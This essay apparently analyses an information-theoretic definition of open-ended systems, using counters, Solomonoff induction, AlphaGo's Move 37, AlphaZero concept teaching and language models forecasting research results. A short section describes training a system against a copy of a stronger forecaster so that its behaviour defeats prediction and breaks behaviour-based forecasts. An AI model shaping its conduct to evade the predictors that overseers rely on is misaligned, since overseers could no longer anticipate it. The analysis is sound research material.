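An uncalibrated observer may badly misjudge their own future loss. Someone who gives a probability of 1% to an event that happens 99% of the time expects to lose 0.08 bits but loses about 6.6 on average. Only 0.08 bits of that loss is entropy. The rest is divergence, which the observer cannot detect from the forecast alone. Mistakes can also make the loss smaller than expected. Someone who gives 60% to an event that happens 90% of the time expects to lose 0.97 bits but loses only 0.80 on average.

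For this reason, a common explanation of novelty is slightly wrong. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* describes novelty, in the sense used by Hughes and colleagues, as greater uncertainty about future observations than about current ones. This description agrees with Hughes and colleagues' definition when the observer is calibrated. But suppose an observer gives a 99% chance that a system will still be unchanged on any future date, when in fact the chance of a change keeps rising. The observer's uncertainty stays at 0.08 bits for every date, but the expected loss rises, so the system meets the novelty condition.

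Observers can measure their ignorance if they can list the possibilities. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. They give heads a probability of 1/2 and expect to lose 1 bit. They can calculate that they would lose only 0.47 bits if they knew the coin's bias, so the other 0.53 bits come from their ignorance. The observer of the counter with an unknown regular movement can similarly calculate how much error their ignorance will cause at every horizon. In both cases, the observer must have included the right explanation among the candidates.

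### Knightian uncertainty

Hughes and colleagues remark that open-ended systems induce Knightian uncertainty. This fails for the ordinary counter but might be true of other systems. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, and whether the remark fits a given case depends on how one interprets this distinction.

On the milder interpretation, the observer doesn't know which probabilities are right. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) treats it as second-order uncertainty, and *Probabilistic aspects of finance* (2013) equates it with uncertainty about the model. The counter that moves in a regular but unknown way fits this description.

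Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, consider a stronger case, outcomes that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. They ask what basis a caveman with no concept of a computer could have for estimating the year someone would invent the graphics processor. They also quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King: "to identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel."

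Somebody who had never seen a wheel could have wondered whether people would some day find a way for one man to move a load that then took ten, and given that a probability. The wheel fits that coarse description, which was available before the invention. Kay and King are right that a detailed description of the wheel was not.

The strong interpretation also fits awkwardly with the rest of the definition. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to have a statistical model that makes a prediction for any future artifact. Log loss can be calculated only for artifacts to which the observer has assigned a probability. They also suggest that reasonable observers might be those whose predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer could carry out exactly. It gives some probability to everything a computer program could produce. An observer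 of this kind would have a probability for every such artifact, and so would not be in Knightian uncertainty in the strong sense about any of them.

Some economists reject Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. If he was right, nobody ever faces Knightian uncertainty, and the remark by Hughes and colleagues would imply that nothing is open-ended, including their own examples.

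Lehman and colleagues reply to Friedman that a neural network will output a probability even for an input unlike anything in its training data, but there is no theoretical reason to expect that probability to be sensible. They compare this to an unfamiliar mushroom that combines features of several edible ones. A model that generalises from the known mushrooms may classify it as safe, though a sensible person would not eat it. They add that Bayesian methods, which weigh hypotheses by their probability, need someone to specify the hypotheses first.

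This reply seems right, and the two parts of the expected loss help explain why. An observer can always produce a forecast and calculate its entropy, but may have no idea how large the divergence is. If that is what Knightian uncertainty is, then open-ended systems induce it only sometimes. The remark may well be true of science or biological evolution, but that would be a discovery about them, since it doesn't follow from the definition.

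Even with this kind of ignorance, an observer can be certain about coarse properties. Suppose the observer has no idea how the operator decides where to move the counter. The operator may be tossing a coin, acting on a whim or trying to mislead people. The figures of 8% and 96% are then worthless. But after 100 steps of one unit each, the counter will still be an even number of units from where it started and no more than 100 away. *Probabilistic aspects of finance* makes a similar point about finance. The British regulator's Turner Review, which examined the subprime crisis, seemed to suggest that Knightian uncertainty lies beyond mathematical analysis. The paper rejects this view and shows that some key arguments about hedging work without probabilities.

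### The surprise examination

Since the 1940s, philosophers have discussed whether people can foresee their own surprise, mostly through a puzzle about a school test. Chow (1998) observes in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* that many mathematicians dismiss such puzzles, but this one has led to a wide variety of philosophical and mathematical work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the standard version. A class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The teacher announces a test for next week and says the students will not be able to know the day beforehand. A student objects that the test can't be on Friday, because by Thursday only Friday would be left and everyone would know. With Friday excluded, a test on Wednesday would be foreseeable on Tuesday, so it can't be on Wednesday either. That leaves Monday, which is now foreseeable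 too. The student concludes that there can be no surprise test, although teachers do give them.

By announcing the test, the teacher tells students only that there will be one, and they can know that without knowing the day. D. J. O'Connor, however, accepted the student's argument in 1948 and held that the teacher defeats her own purpose by announcing the test. L. Jonathan Cohen agreed two years later, saying that making the announcement makes it false.

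Paul Weiss argued in 1952 that statements about a free future choice are not yet true, so the student cannot know that the announcement is true. W. V. O. Quine replied in 1953 that we can keep the principle that every statement is true or false. In his view, the student's argument shows only that the student doesn't know that the announcement is true, so a test on any day, even Friday, would be unforeseen. *On Two Versions of 'the Surprise Examination Paradox'* (2013) similarly finds no paradox, only a valid argument against the assumption that the student knows on the first morning that the teacher will do as she said. The difficulty with Quine's solution is that people seem to learn things from announcements. If a teacher tells her class which topics she will cover, they normally know afterwards.

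Another approach is to treat the teacher as someone who tries to defeat predictions. In 1964 Michael Scriven imagined a Predictor who can calculate anyone's choices and an Avoider who has the same information, repeats the calculation and does something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected that each might have time to finish calculating against any given opponent, but they might not both have time when they face each other. Whether or not they do, Predictor can limit its loss by forecasting with probabilities. If Avoider has two options, Predictor can give each a probability of 1/2 and will lose exactly 1 bit, whichever one Avoider chooses.

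The puzzle is a poor guide to open-ended systems for two reasons. In the puzzle, surprise is all or nothing, whereas expected loss comes in degrees. The student's argument also starts from the last possible day, but an infinitely open-ended system has no last artifact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another teacher, who rolls a die at the start of every class and gives a quiz whenever it shows a six. Her students can be certain, without paradox, that there will be more quizzes and that each will come on a day to which they had given a probability of only 1/6.

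### Blindspots

The philosopher Roy Sorensen gave a more useful diagnosis in his book *Blindspots* (1988). A person's blindspot is a statement that could be true but that the person cannot know. For example, "It is raining and Anna does not know it" may be true, and her neighbour may know it. Anna can't know it, because if she knew it was raining, the second half of the statement would be false.

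Suppose Monday and Wednesday have passed without a test. The announcement now amounts to "The test is tomorrow and you don't know it", which is a blindspot for the student. The student may have known on Sunday that the announcement was true, but can't still know it on Thursday. The argument rules out Friday by assuming that the student does still know it, so it fails at its first step. Unlike Quine, Sorensen can allow that the student learns something from the announcement.

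Probabilities make it seem less odd that a student could lose knowledge just because two lessons pass without a test. Suppose that on Sunday the student gives a test on Monday, Wednesday or Friday a probability of 30% each, and no test at all 10%. If there has been no test by Thursday, the probability that there won't be one has risen to 25%. A test would carry 1.74 bits of surprise on Monday, 1.22 on Wednesday and 0.42 on Friday, so even Friday's test would be a mild surprise.

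The same distinction applies to any observer. "*X* will happen and I do not expect it" is a blindspot for the person who says it. Someone who keeps seeing events happen after giving them a 1% chance may conclude that the next one will probably happen too. But then they should give it a higher probability, and they would no longer find it unexpected. Somebody else can know the whole statement without difficulty.

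"Something will surprise me" is different because it doesn't identify the surprise. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, everyone can know beforehand that they gave the winning number, whichever it is, a one-in-a-million chance, so the result will have a surprisal of 19.9 bits. A person who makes 500 independent and calibrated forecasts of 1% can be more than 99% sure that at least one of the events will happen, without knowing which. The novelty condition likewise requires that there always be harder artifacts to come, but doesn't identify them. An observer can therefore know that a system will keep producing artifacts that are hard for them to predict, so "this system is open-ended for me" is not a blindspot.

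This holds even if the observer and the system are the same. Hughes and colleagues allow for such cases and give the example of a person who has a series of "Eureka moments", each building on the last. A mathematician can't know in January what idea will come to her in March, because knowing it would mean she had already had it. But she may have good reason to think she will have solved her problem by then, especially if she has solved many like it.

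People can also act on the knowledge that something unforeseen will happen. Lehman and colleagues point out that in normal conditions an aircraft might do slightly better with only enough fuel to reach its destination. But extra fuel helps in many emergencies, including some that nobody has thought of. They are less impressed by classifiers that try to detect objects outside the categories they have learned. Such a classifier can flag an object as unfamiliar, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

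## Whether a stronger observer can forecast what surprises a weaker one

A system can be open-ended for one observer and fully predictable for another, because the novelty and learnability conditions concern only the first observer's expected losses. They don't limit how well anyone else can predict the system.

AlphaZero learned to play Go entirely from games against itself. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go and tries to predict how often each of AlphaZero's successive policies would beat the oracle. The oracle never finds a policy novel, so AlphaZero is open-ended for human experts but not for the oracle. An average player finds the policies novel earlier in training than an expert does, but eventually can no longer learn from them because the style of play becomes too strange.

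The oracle does so well partly because its prediction task is easy. Any policy that falls well short of perfection will almost never beat a perfect player, so the answer is always close to zero. Knowing the best moves would help the oracle less if it had to predict which moves AlphaZero will favour after another week of training, because imperfect policies often play other moves. Playing Go perfectly is a different skill from forecasting a Go program, so here one observer is stronger than another if it has a lower expected loss on the same artifacts, with the same measure of loss.

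### Information, computation and models

An observer may be stronger because it has more information. If the operator of the coin-toss counter makes all the tosses in advance and shows one person the list, that person can forecast every position without error, while everyone else finds the counter as open-ended as before.

More computation helps when the facts are available but the answer takes work. Two people may both know the rules and the starting state of a simulated world, but only the one with the faster computer can find out what it will contain after a million steps before the simulation itself gets there. (For some systems there may be no quicker way than to run every step, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility.)

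An observer with a better model can forecast more accurately than another who has the same data and the same computer. If a counter drifts steadily upwards, an observer who never considers drift will keep making forecasts that are too low, while one who allows for it can estimate the drift from the same positions.

Sometimes neither of two observers is stronger than the other. Suppose each artifact consists of the positions of two coin-toss counters. Ruth has seen the list of future tosses for the left counter, and Omar has seen the list for the right one. At a horizon of *h* steps, Ruth's expected squared error is zero on the left counter and *h* on the right, and Omar's is the reverse. If they shared their lists, they could predict both counters exactly.

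Hughes and colleagues mention that researchers have found Go strategies that beat programs modelled on AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. When someone uses such a strategy against one of these programs, an amateur who knows it can predict the result better than a professional who has never heard of it. The professional is probably better at predicting most of the program's other games.

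### A counter with a secret seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the standard definition, which requires that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length) can tell the output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator meets this definition exactly when no such algorithm can predict the next bit of its output noticeably better than by guessing.

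Now suppose a generator replaces the coin. The counter moves up by 1 when the generator produces a 1 and down by 1 when it produces a 0. The operator picks a random 256-bit seed and keeps it secret, but everyone knows the generator's program.

If an observer without the seed always forecasts the present position, the expected squared error at a horizon of *h* steps must be practically *h* with the generator, as it was with a real coin. Anyone can quickly calculate the squared error from the output, so if its average differed noticeably from *h*, they could use the difference as a quick test to tell the generator from a coin. By definition, no such test exists. The loss therefore rises by about 1 with each extra step of the horizon and falls by about 1 with each new position seen, so both conditions hold.

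An observer with the seed can run the program ahead and predict every position exactly. Its expected loss is zero at every horizon, so both conditions fail for this observer. The two observers watch the same counter and know the same program, and differ only in whether they have the 256-bit seed.

The average in "expected loss" has to run over all the seeds the operator might have chosen. Once the operator has chosen one, nothing about the counter is random, and identical copies with the same seed would all do the same thing. A generator with a fixed amount of memory must eventually repeat itself, so the counter is only finitely open-ended, though the window can be far longer than anyone will watch.

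The other two sources of strength can also make the generator predictable. An observer with unlimited computing power can find the seed by trying all 2^256 possibilities and keeping those that fit the moves so far. After 276 moves, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a million. No one will ever complete this search in practice, because a computer testing a billion billion seeds per second would need more than 10^51 years.

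A better model can achieve the same thing with little computation if the operator carelessly uses his date of birth as the seed. An observer who suspects this has only about 36,500 dates in a century to try, and about 35 moves are enough to identify the right one. Another observer with the same computer and the same moves who never thinks of this will still find the counter unpredictable.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, though cryptographers conjecture that they do. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Even without the conjecture, an observer who holds a list of real coin tosses made in advance can forecast results that surprise an observer without the list. If the conjecture is true, a short secret can be enough to give the stronger observer this advantage, and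 the weaker observer cannot make up for lacking the secret by watching for longer.

### A sequence to defeat any program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computer program could predict every system that is predictable at all. He was criticizing Carnap, who hoped to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. Putnam thought that such a definition would amount to the design for a universal learning machine, as Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. The machine would have to be computable and eventually detect any pattern that a program can generate. Putnam proved that no machine of the kind Carnap had in mind can meet both requirements.

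Given any predictor, the proof shows how to build a sequence of zeros and ones that defeats it. At each step, the predictor runs on the sequence so far. If it gives a 1 a probability above one half, the next symbol is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half, so it loses at least 1 bit at every step. The sequence is computable because the predictor is computable.

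Such a sequence can be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of ones + 1)/(symbols seen + 2). At the start this is 1/2, so the first symbol is 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. The estimate returns to 1/2, so the third symbol is 1, which raises the estimate to 3/5 and makes the fourth symbol 0. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is easy to continue.

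A second predictor that contains a copy of the first can forecast this sequence perfectly, by running the copy and predicting the opposite. But the second predictor is also a program, so there is a sequence that it fails to predict and a third predictor can. For every computable observer, however strong, there is a sequence that another computable observer predicts far better.

A sequence that defeats a predictor is not open-ended for that predictor, though. After any given history, Laplace's rule assigns the same probability of a 0 to every future position, however distant. After ten symbols of the alternating sequence, that probability is 1/2, so the loss is 1 bit for every future symbol. The novelty condition fails because no future symbol is harder to predict than any other. The learnability condition also fails, because a longer history can make a prediction worse. For example, the hundredth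 symbol is a 0, and after eleven symbols the rule gives this a probability of only 6/13, which raises the loss to about 1.12 bits.

Much the same is true of other victims. Their loss on the next symbol is always at least 1 bit, the loss from a blind guess. The learnability condition requires this loss to have fallen from its level in earlier forecasts of the same symbol, which is possible only if all those forecasts were worse than blind guesses.

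Putnam believed that human science escapes his argument because scientists keep proposing new hypotheses. If they always accept the first hypothesis on their list that fits all the data so far, they will eventually settle on the true one, provided that somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that this is no advantage over Carnap's approach, because any such method with a definite way of producing hypotheses faces the same difficulty.

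### How complex an observer has to be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg works out how complex a predictor must be to predict every sequence up to a given complexity. He measures a sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it, and measures predictors the same way. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. His main theorem is that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must have a complexity of at least about *n* bits.

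A program that generates the defeating sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Suppose that a 500-bit predictor could learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. Its defeating sequence has a complexity of slightly more than 500 bits, so the predictor would have to learn that one too, which is impossible.

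Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* bits is enough. It must be given the number of programs of up to *n* bits that produce output forever. It runs all the programs in parallel until that many have produced enough symbols, then uses one whose output matches the sequence so far to predict the next symbol.

An observer of one particular system may be much simpler than the system itself. A sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with nothing but zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always predicts 0 will learn it. A single simple predictor can also learn every sequence for which some program generates the *n*th symbol in fewer than 2^*n* steps. This predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps, a total of about 6 × 10^60 steps after 100 symbols. The moves of the counter with the secret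 seed are a sequence of this type, so the obstacle to predicting them is time rather than the observer's complexity.

There is also a limit to what anyone can prove about powerful predictors. Legg shows that every consistent formal system that can express such claims has a complexity threshold. For any level above it, the system cannot prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even if the predictor does. He estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits. Researchers would then have to find out mainly by experiment how good a very general predictor is.

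### A thousand bits of surprise

Solomonoff induction satisfies Putnam's first requirement by giving up the second. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published the idea of considering every program that might be generating a sequence. A program of *k* bits starts with a weight of 2^−*k*, so simpler explanations count for more. To make a prediction, one adds up the weights of the programs that agree with everything seen so far. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from totaling more than 1.

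Suppose that a 1,000-bit program generates a deterministic sequence. This program alone contributes 2^−1000 to the probability of the sequence, and other programs can only add to that. Solomonoff's predictor therefore gives the first *N* symbols together a probability of at least 2^−1000, however large *N* is. That probability is also the product of the probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*_*N* that the predictor gives to each symbol in turn, after seeing the ones before it. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

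−log₂ *q*₁ − log₂ *q*₂ − … − log₂ *q*_*N* ≤ 1,000 bits

The left side is the predictor's total log loss. Since *N* can be as large as we like, the total over the infinite future is at most 1,000 bits. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the general version of this argument. Each time the predictor gives the right symbol a probability of one half or less, its total loss grows by at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. It can give the right symbol a probability of 90% or less at most about 6,600 times.

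The bound applies to an observer who keeps learning and predicts one step ahead. The novelty condition freezes the observer's knowledge, but the bound also limits a frozen observer's loss. A single distant symbol is at least as probable as the whole stretch of sequence up to and including it. The frozen observer's loss on that symbol therefore can't exceed the total loss still to come, which must shrink towards zero as the observer sees more, because the overall sum is finite. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accordingly describes the method as an excellent predictor many steps ahead. The frozen observer's losses might still rise as it predicts further ahead, as they do for the thermostat's room, but they stay below this shrinking limit.

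The bound is often far too pessimistic. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats one random 512 × 512-pixel colour picture forever. Describing the picture takes about 6.3 million bits, so the bound allows for that much loss, though any sensible observer would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. They prove a better bound for observers who have already seen part of a sequence. It depends on how many more bits are needed to describe the system given what the observer has seen, which is hardly any after one picture.

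For random systems, the bound limits only the loss that comes from having the wrong probabilities. The coin behind the counter is fair, so Solomonoff's predictor soon gives heads and tails nearly equal probabilities, but it still loses about 1 bit on every toss.

An observer with an exact copy of a random system still can't tell what the original will do. Suppose the observer sets a second coin-toss counter to the same position as the first and runs it for 100 steps. The copy's tosses are independent of the original's, so its final position is only a sample of what might happen. Using that sample as a forecast gives an expected squared error of 200, because the copy's random movement adds to the original's. Predicting that the original will end at its present position gives an error of 100. Averaging the results of 100 copies reduces the error from 200 to 101. Running copies helps an observer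 estimate the probabilities, but it adds nothing if the observer already knows them.

### Would ideal observers agree?

Hughes and colleagues answer the worry that open-endedness is subjective with their idea of reasonable observers, who come to approximate Solomonoff induction. They suggest that all such observers would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended.

The problem is that these observers would agree that very little is open-ended. Their losses on any deterministic program would shrink towards zero, so no such program would be open-ended for them in more than a technical sense. This includes an AlphaGo training run whose random numbers all come from a program with a fixed seed. The coin-toss counter would still satisfy the original definition, but only because its tosses are random. If we count only the log loss above that of the best possible predictor, and require this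 excess to be unbounded, no system whose probabilities a program can calculate is open-ended for these observers.

The observers could also take a very long time to agree. A program's length depends on the programming language, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that there is no consensus on a standard one. If translating between two languages takes 300 bits, a system that needs 1,000 bits in one observer's language may need 1,300 in another's, which allows for 300 more bits of surprise. Chernov and colleagues add that because the method covers so many systems, we can say nothing useful in general about how good its predictions will be at any particular moment.

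The most serious problem is that no real observer can carry out Solomonoff induction. A program can produce better and better lower estimates of the probability that the method gives to a sequence, but nobody can tell how close an estimate is. For every computable approximation, there is also a sequence on which it never does better than guessing, but which Solomonoff's predictor learns after a finite loss. Sterkenburg concludes that approaching the right answer from below isn't enough for a universal learning machine, because predictions require conditional probabilities, and Putnam's argument applies again to those.

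### When the stronger observer shares its forecasts

Suppose an observer with the list of future tosses tells a second observer where the counter will be in 100 steps. Without the message, the second observer's expected log loss on that position is about 4.4 bits. The message reduces the loss to zero. With an efficient code, the message also needs about 4.4 bits on average, because log loss is a code length.

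Under the definition, the listener is now a different observer. The learnability condition already fails for position 100, because further observations cannot reduce a loss of zero. Later positions are still novel to the listener. The expected squared error on position 1,000 has fallen only from 1,000 to 900, and the error is larger for positions further ahead. To remove the remaining novelty, the stronger observer has to keep supplying forecasts, which takes 1 bit for each further step. If a pseudorandom generator drives the counter, the 256-bit seed is enough.

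Hughes and colleagues allow groups such as companies and governments to be observers. If the listener can ask the stronger observer about any step at any time, we can treat the two as one observer whose loss is zero at every step and for whom the counter has no novelty. A person can therefore make a system stop being open-ended for her by hiring a good enough forecaster, without changing the system.

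The counter remains novel to the listener if the forecaster tells her only coarse properties of its future. Suppose she asks whether the counter will be within 20 units of its present position in 100 steps. She already gives this a probability of 96%, so the answer lowers her expected loss on the exact position by only about 0.2 bits, from 4.4 to roughly 4.1. No yes-or-no answer can lower it by more than 1 bit on average, and her expected loss grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

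A long series of answers can reveal more than that. If the answer is yes for every step up to the 150th and no for the 151st, she can work out that the counter will then be exactly 21 units away, though not on which side.

### Training a system to surprise the forecaster

This assumes that the forecasts do not affect the system. Hughes and colleagues require that the observer cannot intervene on the system, but a laboratory that reads a forecast of its next paper may decide to write a different one. They also describe a "proxy observer", a predictor inside the system that steers it towards artifacts that an outside observer will find novel and learnable. Developers could use a copy of the stronger observer as the proxy and reward the system whenever the copy predicts badly.

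If the system is rewarded only for surprise, it can run the copy and choose whichever option the copy gives the lowest probability, producing a defeating sequence. Like Scriven's Predictor, the stronger observer can limit its loss by giving every option the same probability. But then it learns nothing from the history, and the system is no more open-ended to that observer than the noisy television.

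Suppose instead that the developers also reward the system when the copy's predictions improve with experience. If the training works, the system becomes open-ended for the stronger observer as well. The stronger observer's detailed forecasts then become much less useful to everyone else. The artifacts may also become too difficult for the weaker observer to learn anything from, as AlphaZero's later policies are for an average Go player. In that case, the system is no longer open-ended for the weaker observer.

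A third observer with copies of both the system and the stronger observer could still predict everything if the system is deterministic and there is enough time to run the copies. Developers could then train the system against the third observer too. The outcome of such a contest depends on which side can simulate the other, and therefore on computing power and what each side keeps secret.

Training of this kind can also spoil forecasts of coarse properties if those forecasts rely on how the system has behaved. A counter that has usually stayed within 20 units of its starting point may stop doing so once training rewards it for leaving that range. Forecasts that rely on what the system can do are safer, because a counter that moves one unit per step cannot get more than 100 units away in 100 steps, whatever the reward.

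## Evidence from pairs of observers

The counter with a secret seed shows that a stronger observer can forecast what surprises a weaker one, but its designer built it to have that property. Evidence about less artificial systems comes from board games, machine learning research and simulated worlds, where observers of different strength have tried to predict the same output. None of the experiments below was designed to test the definition by Hughes and colleagues, and several counted correct answers instead of measuring expected loss.

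### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth row, near the edge of the board. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37*, professional commentators at first took this for a mistake, because Go tradition strongly disfavoured such placements at that stage. AlphaGo won the game. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until one of its moves changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Hassabis (2026), the company's head, still calls Move 37 creative in *From games to biology and beyond*.

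AlphaGo contained two predictors that rated the move differently. One was its policy network, a neural network first trained on thousands of expert games to predict how people play. Envisioning reports that this network put the probability of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of 13.3 bits. The other was AlphaGo's search, which tried out continuations and estimated who would win from the resulting positions. The search concentrated on moves to which the policy network gave a high probability. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the search must have given the move a very high value to choose it despite its low probability.

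The policy network's figure may well have been accurate for human players, and it was a poor forecast only if used to predict AlphaGo. The search chose the move rather than forecasting it. A second copy of AlphaGo, run on the same position before the first copy moved, would be a genuine stronger observer. Bailey points out that the search involves random sampling, so even identical copies might not always agree. If nine copies in ten had chosen the move, an observer who knew this would have lost only 0.15 bits when AlphaGo played it.

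Go players have learned from AlphaGo since then. Hughes and colleagues claim that people who study its play do better against it, citing a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues. But a higher win rate need not mean a lower prediction loss, since playing Go and predicting a Go program's moves are different skills. To test whether people have learned in the sense the definition requires, researchers would have to ask them to assign probabilities to AlphaGo's moves before and after they studied its games.

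### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, ran a similar test in chess. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people can learn, but that are missing from human games. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

They represented each concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they took a position, the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose, and several lines that it rejected. They looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher than the rejected lines at every step, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, chose different moves.

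Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar or useful in only a single position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions that called for the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

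For the second filter, they recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived both.

The earlier version of AlphaZero was itself a weaker observer, and it learned from a small set of examples. After 50 epochs (passes through the data), it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 epochs of self-play.

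Each grandmaster chose moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of these positions before choosing moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The numbers below follow from the percentages that Schut and colleagues report.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
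|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The gain is sizeable, but the second set of positions may have been easier than the first. There was also no comparison group, since all four studied AlphaZero's analysis, so we can't tell, as we can with the network, how much they would have gained from practising on ordinary positions.

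The scoring may also hide some of what the players learned. They often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. A score based on probabilities would have given them credit. If a player's probability for AlphaZero's move rose from 2% to 40%, the loss on that move would fall from 5.6 bits to 1.3, even if the player still preferred another move.

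Some concepts were harder to learn. One grandmaster solved none of the four positions for a concept that combined placing one's own pieces better with restricting the opponent's, then solved two of the four new ones. For another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before studying the concept but missed AlphaZero's move in a later position.

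The experiment therefore suggests that people can learn some concepts that AlphaZero has learned and that don't appear in human games. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's chess people can't learn. We can't estimate this from the concepts that the first filter removed, because the learner at that stage was a network, and Schut and colleagues note that what is teachable to a network may differ from what is teachable to a person.

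### Which research idea will work?

In both games, the system itself was the stronger predictor. Predicting research results is a more independent test, because the predictor need not resemble the people or machines that produce them.

In an early example, Luo and colleagues (2024) reported that language models surpass human experts at predicting neuroscience results. According to Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, language models rewrote the results in published abstracts but left the background and method unchanged, and the predictor had to pick out the original. Wen and colleagues consider this task easy because even a small fine-tuned model got over 80% right. The people who wrote the original abstracts also knew their results, so their wording of the background may have contained hints.

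Wen and colleagues set a harder task in machine learning. The predictor reads descriptions of two methods, with all results left out, and predicts which does better on a set of standard tests. The methods might be two ways to get around a chatbot's safety rules, for example. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined it with a program that searches older papers for relevant findings. They also recruited 25 experts, who worked in groups of five on topics they knew.

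On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system chose correctly 29 times. A majority vote of the experts was right 22 times, about as often as random guessing. The best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, brought the experts' total to 27. The system did better than the experts, but 45 pairs are too few to say by how much. Random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time.

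On the full test of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without the extra training was right about half the time. In this case, learning from older pairs helped the weaker observer with newer ones. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, improved much less with the same 6,000 pairs, from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from better reasoning and more recent knowledge. The experts did not study the 6,000 pairs, so nobody knows whether they would have caught up if they had.

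Each model answered every question twice, with the two ideas in reverse order the second time, and an answer counted only if it was right both times. A model that guesses at random each time will score 25%, and one that guesses once and keeps its choice will score 50%. An untrained model that scores about 50% may therefore have some ability to answer the questions but lose points for inconsistency.

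A predictor might also be right for shallow reasons, such as a preference for complicated ideas. Wen and colleagues tested 289 such features. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the better idea had more of the feature, and 68.5% when it did not. These cues probably help the system a little, but can't account for most of its success. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also had little effect on its predictions.

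Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried a similar task with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and the same strict scoring. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language processing. On the 869 test pairs, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without such training. Apparently, a small observer with experience of a field can predict its results better than a larger observer without that experience.

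This advantage mostly disappeared outside the field. Mule and colleagues also collected 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. The best version of the small model got 49.1% of these right and GPT-5 got 46.0%, so neither beat someone who guesses once and sticks to the guess. One trained version did better on 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected independently, getting 67.5% right. But its explanations sometimes preferred an idea for being more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

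### Has the predictor already seen the answer?

A language model can achieve a low loss on these tests by memorizing results that appear in its training data, a problem known as contamination.

Wen and colleagues used test pairs in which at least one idea appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and limited the search program to papers from before that date. They also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished research, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. Researchers had spent an average of over 100 hours per idea to find out which worked better. The system got 21 of the 33 right.

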